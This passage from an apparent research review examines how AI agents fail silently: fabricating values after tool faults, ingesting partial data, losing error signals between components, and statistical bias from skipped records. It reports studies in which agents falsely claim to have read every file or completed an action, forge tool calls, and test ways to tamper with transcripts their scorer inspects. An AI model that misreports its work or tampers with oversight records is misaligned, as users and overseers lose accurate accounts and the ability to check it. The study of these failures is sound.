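*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) reports a similar result with simpler tasks. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a single value, such as a bank balance or a patient's haemoglobin, and made the tool return a reply without it. When the reply had an error status, the model never gave an unsupported value or a false reason for refusing. When the status was "ok", it did one or the other 45.3% of the time if "[REDACTED]" stood in place of the value, 8.1% if the reply was empty and 3.5% if the reply broke off before the value.

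Truncation was the most harmful fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study but the least harmful of the unannounced faults here, because the users asked for different things. A model asked for one balance has nothing to report if the reply breaks off before it, but a model asked for a total can still add up the rows it received. The hospital's list is like the total, because a list of 400 critical results looks as complete as a list of 500.

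The 45.3% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model repeats unusable content. An answer like "The balance is [REDACTED]" would qualify, although most users would see that the balance is missing.

### Retries and silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less when they retried a failing call more times, though one might expect repeated failures to lead to more fabrication. When the fault never cleared, agents that retried the call three times or more fabricated 7.0% of their answers and failed honestly in 82.2% of runs. Agents that retried it once or not at all fabricated 20.7%.

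These figures do not show that retrying makes an agent honest, because they count only retries of calls that visibly failed. A call that returns half a table does not visibly fail, so all the partial-data runs fall in the low-retry group, whatever the agent did, and raise that group's fabrication rate. By contrast, an agent that kept retrying a forbidden file received a clear refusal each time.

Kaynar and colleagues counted how many times agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs (91%), the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. The researchers call this silent ingestion because the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it.

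The 91% includes runs in which the agent repeated the call once, so it only loosely measures how agents respond when they first receive partial data. It also appears to include the 84 runs in which the partial-data fault changed nothing and the agent had no reason to repeat the call. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. Repeating it probably would not have helped much here, because the testbed returned the same damaged data every time.

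The term also suggests that the agent overlooked something it could have seen. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can't be assumed in a planted-fault study. The benchmark, which has retail and airline tasks, recorded when the agent was first shown evidence against a planted falsehood. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the falsehood and such evidence appeared at some point, but in only 17 of those runs did it appear before the agent first used the affected information.

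In the revenue example, the agent could have found the missing rows another way, but nothing in the reply prompted it to look. The results of Kaynar and colleagues are therefore better evidence that agents rarely look for missing data than that they ignore warnings.

### Removing the written reasoning

Agents usually write a few sentences of reasoning before each tool call. To test whether this reasoning helps, Kaynar and colleagues repeated the runs without it. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without), but the share of fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% when a tool returned partial data.

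Since correct answers did not change, the additional fabrications must have replaced honest failures, which fell from 37.1% to about 29%. Written reasoning therefore made the agents more likely to admit that they had no answer, presumably because a sentence such as "this result looks incomplete" affects what the model writes next. Even with reasoning, agents fabricated 38% of their answers when the data were partial.

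### How often agents notice a wrong result

An agent can give a wrong answer because it missed a problem, or because it noticed the problem and carried on. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents noticed the problem. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. In each faulted trial, one tool call went wrong. In three of the four types of faulted trial, the agent received an explicit error. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned wrong content: a number changed by 20 to 60%, a field replaced or an item dropped from a list.

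A separate model then read what the agent wrote after the result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge did not know which trials contained a fault. Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and quiet faults in 58.8%. They also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so part of the 58.8% reflects a general habit of voicing doubts.

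Even so, 58.8% is far above the 12% of Li and colleagues. Kraishan counted whether agents remarked on the problem, while Li and colleagues counted whether they tried again, so the two figures measure different things. Kraishan's agents also had more evidence that something was wrong. An altered number could contradict something already in the conversation, as when a fuel level exceeded the size of the tank, whereas half a revenue table contradicts nothing. Kraishan's figure combines altered numbers with shortened lists, so we can't tell from it how often agents noticed that an item was missing.

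The quiet faults hardly affected the usual measure of success, the state of the simulated system at the end of the task. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. With a quiet fault, the figure was 60.4%, which is within normal variation. If an agent only reads a wrong value and passes it on, the user gets a wrong report but the files and bookings are still correct, so a benchmark that checks only them would miss the failure.

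Kraishan also added a line to the instructions of two models, telling them to check after every call whether the result was as expected. The models detected 60.6% of the quiet faults without the line and 59.6% with it. Kraishan tested only one sentence on one model family, but the honesty instruction that Kaynar and colleagues tested did not reduce fabrication on partial data either.

The measure is rough. Kraishan coded a sample of trials by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9% of them. The measure also counts an agent as having missed a fault if it noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it.

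### Stronger models and reasoning models

Across the studies, agents handle explicit errors much better than silent ones. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that recovery rates in tasks with several possible tool paths dropped by 37.15% when the fault produced no explicit error. The studies conflict on whether stronger models notice silent faults more often.

Some of the evidence favours stronger models. Sethi and colleagues found higher rates of unsupported answers in smaller models. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. Larger models generally repeated the wrong content less often. Two Qwen models also repeated it less often when they reasoned before answering. There were exceptions to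 the pattern by size. On arithmetic, for example, gpt-oss-120b repeated 58.0% of the wrong results, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b repeated 54.6%.

Stronger models still had this problem, however. When Yang and colleagues ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, each model repeated the planted answer about half the time. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed much less often than Llama-3.1-8B, but its failures were more likely to be silent. Just over half of them were fabricated answers, compared with about a third for the Llama model.

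Other results point the opposite way. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. In each pair, the reasoning model noticed fewer faults, and the overall gap was 9.3 percentage points. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) let language models consult a graph neural network, a model trained on data about connected items. Stronger language models adopted the network's output more completely, even where they had a better alternative.

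Dip and colleagues tested agents on a service that silently miscounted records and returned only the count. Of three GPT-5.6 models, Sol gave the most correct answers when the service worked (98.6%) and the most wrong answers when it miscounted (89.4%). The corresponding figures for Luna were 84.7% and 59.0%. On nine real APIs with a small error in the documentation, however, Sol did better than Luna, giving a wrong count in 48.9% of runs against Luna's 75.6%. In the benchmark, the bare count contained no sign of the fault and only further queries could have exposed it, so Sol's result there is hardly evidence of carelessness.

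The studies may disagree about reasoning partly because they measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues removed a model's written reasoning and graded its final answers. Kraishan looked at what models wrote after a tool result, so a reasoning model that expressed doubts only in its private reasoning would score badly. In some of the reasoning that Yang and colleagues examined, the model questioned a result and even stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

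General knowledge could also explain part of the advantage Yang and colleagues found in larger models. Models repeated wrong search results less often for old, stable facts, which they are most likely to have learned in training. For example, all 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. A model cannot have learned a patient's potassium level from this morning in training, so even a stronger model that receives 392 of 400 laboratory results has no knowledge of its own to check them against.

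## How an incomplete run is reported as complete

Suppose the hospital replaces its faulty loop with the version that records an outcome for each result. The program's log now lists each day's 8 unreadable results. But ward staff read only the agent's final message, and several programs and models may rewrite the information before it reaches that message.

The agent might also split the 25 days among five sub-agents, which are further agents that it starts to do part of the work. The first agent is then the coordinator: it hands out the work, collects the sub-agents' summaries and writes the final message. Each sub-agent gets 2,000 results, 40 of them unreadable, and lists 80 critical results when it should list 100. The unreadable results can disappear from the account at four points:

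| Point | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | 1,960 results read and 40 labelled "unreadable" | "0 failed", because the counter looks only for the label "failed" |
| Sub-agent's summary | 40 intensive-care results unreadable because their values arrived as text | "Minor formatting issues in some rows" |
| Coordinator's merge | Five lists and five notes about formatting | One list of 400 critical results, without the notes |
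| Final message | The merged list and the instruction to read 10,000 results | "All 10,000 results processed" |

Any of these losses can mislead the wards. In the last row, the coordinator writes its message from the plan instead of the log, so the message would be the same after a perfect run.

### Error signals lost between components

Wu's study of a personal-assistant system has already given us real cases of the first two losses: a counter that ignored crashed checks, and an error whose cause was reduced to "HTTP 502". The system also reported planned work as done. A weekly job was supposed to have a language model write a review. When the call to the model failed, the job filled the page with leftover headings, but its status file still recorded that the model had written the review, because the code made that entry on every run. The page looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection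 for weeks.

Some of the system's automated checks had a similar fault. The software that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field of a settings file, so for months 67 checks ran an empty program and passed. The fault was discovered only when somebody broke a rule on purpose to test a new check, and the check still passed.

The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one computer. Wu's 22 incidents date from April to June 2026, and in each, something failed while every automated indicator showed normal operation. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, with the failed backup lasting longest. The 13-hour case began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software reserved. If that file contained any text, the model had to answer with a fixed acknowledgement, which another component then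 deleted from outgoing messages. The user got no replies for 13 hours, although each component worked as its designers intended.

According to Wu, how long a fault went unnoticed depended on where it was and had little to do with how complicated the code was. Faults inside one program were found quickly. Those that went unnoticed for a long time were between programs, where no test ran. For example, one finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, and the tool that installed the schedule could show a green check mark even when installation had failed.

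A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and concluded that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them.

Wu gives the 70% figure as a rough share, and it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Tests score low partly because the faults they caught early never became silent incidents. The sample also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest silence may well exceed 60 days. As noted earlier, the incidents come from one system, its operators classified them, and an AI drafted the paper.

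### Error text that became news

An error message can reach the user in a form nobody recognises as an error. The false report of a crisis at Hugging Face began with one invalid character in text from the web. The character cut short a request to a language model, and the service returned an error. The program printed that error to the same output channel as its results, so the error text ended up among the notes that the model analysed. Wu's most important repair, a change of a few characters, was to send log messages to a separate channel.

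Wu counts four incidents of this kind. In another, a system alert stayed in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third, an evening digest announced a software release that had never happened. The fourth is the weekly review job, where ordinary code produced the misleading page after the model call failed.

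In the three cases where a model wrote the false text, the input contained errors, alerts or background information that were not labeled as such. The user still received fluent text, so a monitor that checks only whether a message was sent would not have detected the failure.

### Claims of having read every file

In these incidents the error signal was lost or changed before it reached a person. An agent can also misreport its work even when it has an accurate record of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) call this overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent overclaims when its final response reports work that its transcript, the record of every tool call and its result, shows it did not do.

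The researchers built five review tasks with 100 to 519 files each. Three involved code, one a set of mathematical proofs, and one a software team's backlog. Each proprietary model could take in any of these collections all at once, so a lack of space could not explain why those models left files unread. The prompts gave the agents no reason to lie and asked them to say how they had scoped their review.

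To check coverage, the researchers counted a file as opened if a tool result contained at least one line that appeared in no other file in the collection. Reads by sub-agents counted, but a file name in a directory listing did not. If any file remained unopened, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final response and report alongside the list of unopened files. It then judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or falsely claimed a complete review.

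Twelve models each did every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. The first four columns of figures in the table are percentages of all runs. The last column is the share of incomplete runs that were misleading, meaning the agent either didn't mention the gap or falsely claimed a complete review.

| Model | All files opened | Gap admitted | Gap unmentioned | False claim of complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
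|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 94.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85.0% |
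| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82.5% |
| All 1,140 runs | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. This is not a fault in itself, because a targeted search can be a sensible way to review a large collection. But the user learned about the unopened files in only about a fifth of those runs, so 54.6% of all runs were misleading.

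In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 files in a proof review but wrote that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that 85 of those files had never reached the model. Grok-4.6 seldom made an outright false claim but usually left the gap unmentioned, so counting only explicit falsehoods would make it look much better than it was.

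The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%. An honest report therefore doesn't mean the review was thorough, but the user at least knows it is incomplete. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, which may account for part of the differences.

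The verdicts seem fairly stable, since the judging model assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. The rates are harder to generalise. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they tried out their designs mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. They also keep the files private so that future models can't train on them, and other researchers need approval to repeat the test exactly.

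### Opening, reading and checking

Smyth and colleagues count a whole file as read once the agent has received a single line of it. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 files, read 57% of the lines and said it had read them all. The benchmark classes this run as complete and does not count the statement as an overclaim. The agent found all three planted errors, so the partial reading did no measurable harm in this case.

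Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. A stricter benchmark that required agents to read each file in full would therefore probably find more false claims.

An agent can also read a line without checking it properly. When all the lines needed to identify a defect had reached the agent, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, missing about one in six. To examine this more closely, the researchers gave a model a single proof that contained a wrong step. In some runs, the model approved the proof. Its reports in those runs restated the wrong step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed that every step had a justification, although the wrong step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text, but they have not established this.

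The hospital's repaired loop shows the same distinction in ordinary code. It opens all 25 daily files and reads all 10,000 results, but it compares only 9,800 of them with the critical limits. "All files opened" and "all results read" would both be true, but the wards need to know that the loop compared only 9,800 results, because 100 of the 200 it didn't compare are critical.

### What a coordinator learns from its sub-agents

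Agents often delegate work. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave at least one task to a sub-agent in 48% of its sessions.

A coordinator typically receives a sub-agent's closing message, not its full transcript. If that message doesn't mention a gap in the work, the coordinator may have no other evidence of it. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues).

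The same researchers tested delegation in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, prohibiting sub-agents in half of the runs and requiring them in the other half.

| Result | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects found | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
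| Misleading runs overall | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegating to sub-agents improved the reviews and reduced the total number of misleading reports. But when one of these delegated reviews was incomplete, the user was even less likely to be told.

The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% does not prove that delegation makes agents less candid. The runs that remained incomplete despite the extra help may have come from harder tasks, where agents might have reported badly even without delegation. The figures also don't show whether sub-agents concealed their gaps or coordinators left out gaps that sub-agents had reported. Distinguishing the two would require comparing each sub-agent's message with the coordinator's report.

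A coordinator can handle this better. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 stated which parts it had read itself and which a sub-agent had read, and said it had verified the sub-agent's main findings before including them.

### Reports compared with the database

When an agent's job is to change records, checking the records shows whether it did. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, which the traveller discovers at check-in.

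ThinkingBox gives an agent a simulated customer and a set of business records, then compares the records after the run with the state they should be in. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it for 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support. In one task, a bank employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it and got an error saying that the employee already had access. The agent then told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." The database contained neither the new permission nor the support ticket that the agent should have created.

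The paper also shows how many failures look like successes from the outside. It covers 79,853 failed trials with 12 models:

| Signs of success | Share of failed trials |
|---|---|
| The agent closed the conversation without an open question | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

A monitor that checked only for these three signs would miss two-thirds of the failures. That share would include agents that closed with "I could not do this", which also ends the conversation cleanly, so it is not the rate of false reports. The benchmark grades the content of the final message in only 30 of the 507 tasks. In the other 477, an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass.

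Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false reports more directly, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that also checks the final state of the records. Of these conversations, 1,730 failed, and Advani automatically sorted their closing messages by wording. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%), or about 6% of all conversations. In 753, it admitted the failure, handed the customer to a person or asked whether to proceed. The other 361 were unclear. Human labels on a sample of 200 matched the automatic sorting in 91.5% of cases.

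False claims accompanied 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such a check discourages false claims, but only one domain had it, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

Advani found a much higher rate, 75.8%, in a second benchmark called AppWorld, where agents record success or failure in a database field. That figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no status, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents misreport their work.

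A second model that reads the conversation may not catch the false claim. Advani asked five models to distinguish false successes from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, no model scored above 0.65 with any prompt. Confident closing language made the models more likely to label a task complete, whether or not it was. Checking the database avoids this problem because the agent's wording doesn't affect the stored records.

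### What laboratories report and what training may explain

Several laboratories now test their models for false claims of completion. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic in its card for GPT-5.6. Smyth and colleagues don't give the cards' scores, so those scores can't be compared with the benchmark results. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment. The share of all sessions with a false report could be much smaller.

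The experiments show that agents' reports often contradict the record of their work, but not why this happens or whether a model represents its claim as false when making it. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent.

They offer two explanations based on training. Graders may have rewarded reports that looked complete, much as Parris supposes that raters reward code that keeps going. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so they never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on long, tedious tasks, and the study does not test either.

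Some evidence supports the first. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This is weak evidence that the training failed, since a model could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a feasible one.

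Miscounting probably does not explain the most extreme cases, such as the agent that opened 1 file and claimed 240. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. But this pattern could arise without any intent to deceive. A model that bases its statement of what it read on the assignment, as the hospital's coordinator did, would make the same claim however little it had read.

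Forged records are stronger evidence of deception. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the real Hugging Face, an event unrelated to the invented crisis in Wu's study. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. Comparing an agent's report with its transcript is therefore reliable only if the agent cannot alter the transcript.

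## Why missing records do not show in the results

Suppose a nurse doesn't trust the agent's message and checks the list itself. She looks up 50 of the 400 entries in the laboratory's system, and each has the right patient, the right test and a value that is critical. She could check the other 350 with the same success and still not learn that 100 critical results are missing, because she is only checking results that are on the list. To find the missing ones, she would have to compare the laboratory's 10,000 results with the list.

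Automatic validation usually misses skipped records too, because it checks only the rows in the output. A typical check tests whether each row's patient number exists and whether its value is a number. The intensive-care results would fail the second test because their values are text, but the loop drops them before the check runs.

The list has perfect precision but poor recall. Precision is the share of listed entries that belong on the list, here 400 of 400. Recall is the share of entries belonging on the list that appear there, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The nurse can measure precision from the list alone, but to measure recall she needs the number 500, which appears nowhere in the output. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reviewers, who can challenge a wrong entry because it is in the text but can find a missing one only by compiling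 the list again.

A more thorough audit would check the computation as well as the rows. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose that an agent record the tables, filters, joins and calculations behind each answer, so that a validator can compare them with the request. They tested this on 100 database questions under three prompts. Depending on the prompt, 46% to 59% of the correct answers came from a computation that failed the checks, though each percentage is based on only 20 to 24 correct answers. Such an audit could catch a wrong join, but Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that it does not certify that the underlying data are complete. A correct query run on only 9,800 of 10,000 results would therefore pass.

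### Random and selective loss

The damage from missing records depends partly on which records are missing. Statisticians use three categories of missing data that go back to Donald Rubin. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) writes them as conditions on M, which is 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it is present. X is the observed data, and Y is the unobserved values.

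Values are missing completely at random if P(M | X, Y) = P(M), meaning that the chance of a value being lost does not depend on the data. A network fault that drops one result in fifty regardless of its content would be an example.

Records are missing at random if P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X). The name is misleading because the loss can follow a pattern, as long as the observed data account for it. For example, code might lose 10% of one ward's results and 1% of another's, but lose high and low values equally often within each ward. An analyst could then correct the overall rate by giving the first ward's surviving results more weight.

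In the remaining category, missing not at random, the chance of a loss still depends on the unobserved value after the analyst accounts for X. Suppose an analyser reports ">10.0" when a potassium level exceeds its measuring range, and the conversion fails on the ">" sign. The code would then lose exactly the highest values.

The hospital's fault formally belongs in the second category, because the loss depends only on the analyser, which the laboratory's export identifies. But reweighting cannot correct for the loss, because it needs some surviving results from the same analyser, and the loop skipped all of them.

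A skipped record is also harder to handle than the textbook case. Statisticians often work with a row with one empty field, and they can use the patient's age or ward to estimate the missing value. Skip-and-continue removes the whole row, including the age and ward. From the output alone, an analyst can't tell which of the three categories applies, or that anything is missing.

### How a 2% loss hides 20% of the critical results

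A short formula gives the error in an average when some records are missing. Let Y be 1 if a result is critical and 0 otherwise, so its average, E[Y], is the share of critical results. Let R = 1 − M, which is 1 if the record survived the pipeline and 0 if it was lost. The average over the surviving records is E[Y | R=1].

The derivation starts from the covariance of R and Y, which is positive if critical results survive more often than others and negative if they survive less often:

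```
Cov(R, Y) = E[RY] − E[R] · E[Y]
```

Since R is either 0 or 1, its average E[R] is simply P(R=1), the share of records that survived. The product RY is zero for every lost record, so E[RY] equals P(R=1) · E[Y | R=1]. Substituting both gives:

```
Cov(R, Y) = P(R=1) · (E[Y | R=1] − E[Y])

E[Y | R=1] − E[Y] = Cov(R, Y) / P(R=1)
```

In the running example, P(R=1) is 0.98 and E[Y] is 0.05. Of the 10,000 results, 400 were critical and survived, so E[RY] is 0.04. The covariance is 0.04 − 0.98 × 0.05 = −0.009, and dividing by 0.98 gives a bias of about −0.0092. The critical rate in the surviving data is therefore 4.08% (400 of 9,800), compared with a true rate of 5%.

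The formula holds for any average, including a mean potassium level. If survival has nothing to do with Y, the covariance is zero and the expected average is correct however many records are lost. The hospital would fare very differently if the same number of results had disappeared at random:

| | No loss | 200 lost at random | 200 lost from one analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results read | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
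| Critical results listed | 500 | About 490 | 400 |
| Critical rate in the output | 5% | About 5% | 4.08% |
| Critical results missed | 0 | About 10 | 100 |

The random loss leaves the sample unbiased, so a manager who only wants the rate can ignore it. But the wards use the results as a list of people to treat, and each of the 10 or so missing results may belong to a patient who needs treatment at once.

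The selective loss is hard to notice even in the rate of critical results. The hospital should get 20 critical results on an average day but gets 16. If critical results occurred independently, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a day with 16 would look ordinary. Over 25 days the shortfall is far too large to be chance, but only someone who already knew the true rate would recognise it. If the pipeline has skipped this analyser since it was installed, everyone is used to 16 a day.

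Knowing how many records failed would at least narrow the possible range of the true rate. If none of the 200 skipped results were critical, the true rate would be 4%, and if all of them were, it would be 6%. A reader who believes the agent processed all 10,000 has no reason to calculate that range.

### Why the lost records are often the unusual ones

Programmers write and test code on the records they have at hand, which are mostly common ones. The records that later cause errors tend to differ from the test data, often in ways related to the patient. A patient with a long history is more likely to have a record that exceeds a length limit. Someone transferred from another hospital may have two patient numbers, so a join finds no match. A small clinic may use an export format the programmer has never seen.

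Health researchers have measured this kind of selective loss in record linkage, which pairs records from different files that belong to the same person. A record that finds no partner often drops out of the analysis, much as it would in an inner join. Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues (2010), in *Data Linkage*, reviewed 33 studies that compared matched records with unmatched ones:

| Characteristic | Studies that compared it | Studies that found a difference |
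|---|---|---|
| Hospital or region | 14 | 13 |
| Socio-economic status | 11 | 9 |
| Age | 18 | 13 |
| Health status | 18 | 13 |
| Ethnic group | 14 | 9 |
| Sex | 10 | 5 |

One of the studies matched mothers to their children's birth records, using the mother's social security number as a key field. The number was missing for 21.4% of mothers under 18, compared with 3.2% of those aged 25 to 29. Very young mothers have a higher risk of complications in pregnancy, so losing their records could make that risk look smaller than it is. In Ontario, community mental health agencies misidentified about 22% of patients by their identifier codes, while psychiatric hospitals misidentified about 0.5%, possibly because the agencies' data-entry staff had higher turnover and less training.

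The bias can go in either direction. Several studies found worse data for premature and low-birth-weight babies, but three found better data for severely ill or injured patients, because hospitals keep fuller records than services that treat milder cases. In those three studies, sicker patients were more likely to appear in the linked data, so the covariance in the formula would be positive and the data would exaggerate how ill people were. One Australian study found lower match rates for Australian-born mothers, who more often used private hospitals that did not record full names.

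These studies are only indirect evidence about pipelines. Some of the differences arose because certain groups refused consent to linkage, which has nothing to do with software errors. Researchers who suspected a difference may also have been more likely to look for one. Bohensky and colleagues found 612 studies that used linkage, but only the 33 compared matched records with unmatched ones. Still, the finding on hospitals and regions is consistent enough to make random loss a poor default assumption. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* adds that even small amounts of linkage error can bias results substantially, which fits the arithmetic of the hospital's 2%.

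### How a missing result becomes a normal one

So far the skipped results are merely absent. A later program can turn them into false statements about patients. Suppose the hospital wants a column in its patient table that shows whether each patient had a critical result. A programmer might fill it with one line:

```python
patient["critical"] = patient["id"] in critical_ids
```

Here `critical_ids` holds the patient numbers from the agent's list. The expression gives False both for a patient whose results were all normal and for an intensive-care patient whose only critical result the loop skipped. The column has no value for "unreadable", so a doctor who sees False will reasonably conclude that the laboratory found nothing alarming.

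Linked health data produce the same error. If researchers link patients to a disease register and treat everyone without a match as free of the disease, each missed link lowers the count of cases. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* calls this under-ascertainment. With a death register, a patient whose death record is not matched appears to be alive. Bohensky and colleagues note that researchers can't easily find these mistakes because they are using the register to find out who has died.

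In database theory, the closed-world assumption treats anything missing from the database as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption is correct when the data are complete for the question being asked. For example, an airline can safely refuse someone who is not on the passenger list if the list covers the whole flight.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when a missing record means "no" and when it means "unknown". One example asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and shows a set of titles without the phrase. If the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. The researchers generated 2,500 pairs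 of cases with the same question and visible facts, changing only the coverage of the source.

The table shows how often three fairly small models answered wrongly, first with a plain prompt and then with one that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. A wrong "no" means the model treated incomplete evidence as complete, and a wrong "unknown" means it treated complete evidence as incomplete.

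| Model | Wrong "no", plain | Wrong "no", rule and reasoning | Wrong "unknown", plain | Wrong "unknown", rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 27.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The rule helped, but much less when the text only implied that a source was partial. Even with the rule and reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" for 6.7% to 22.1% of those sources. Telling the models to prefer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one type of error with another. For Qwen, wrong "no" answers fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, while wrong "unknown" answers rose from 13.2% to 30.6%. The correct labels came from how the researchers built the examples, not from human readers, who might disagree about what some sources imply. Larger models may do better.

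A model that passed this test perfectly would still fail at the hospital. The agent's list comes with the statement "all results processed", which describes the evidence as complete. If the model were asked whether a patient missing from the list had a critical result, it would correctly apply the rule and answer no, even if the agent had skipped that patient's record.

A model that detects a gap does not always act on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models may detect that a question lacks essential information and still give a definite answer.

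### Averages, dashboards and trained models

Each further step makes the loss harder to trace. The average functions in SQL and pandas leave out missing values by default. Spark's default setting keeps the 8 unreadable results as rows without a value, so a dashboard could show "400 results" beside an average that covers only 392. If the dashboard divides the 16 critical results by all 400 rows, it gets 4.0%, which counts the 8 empty values as not critical. Once the dashboard stores only the percentage, nobody can tell from it that any values were missing.

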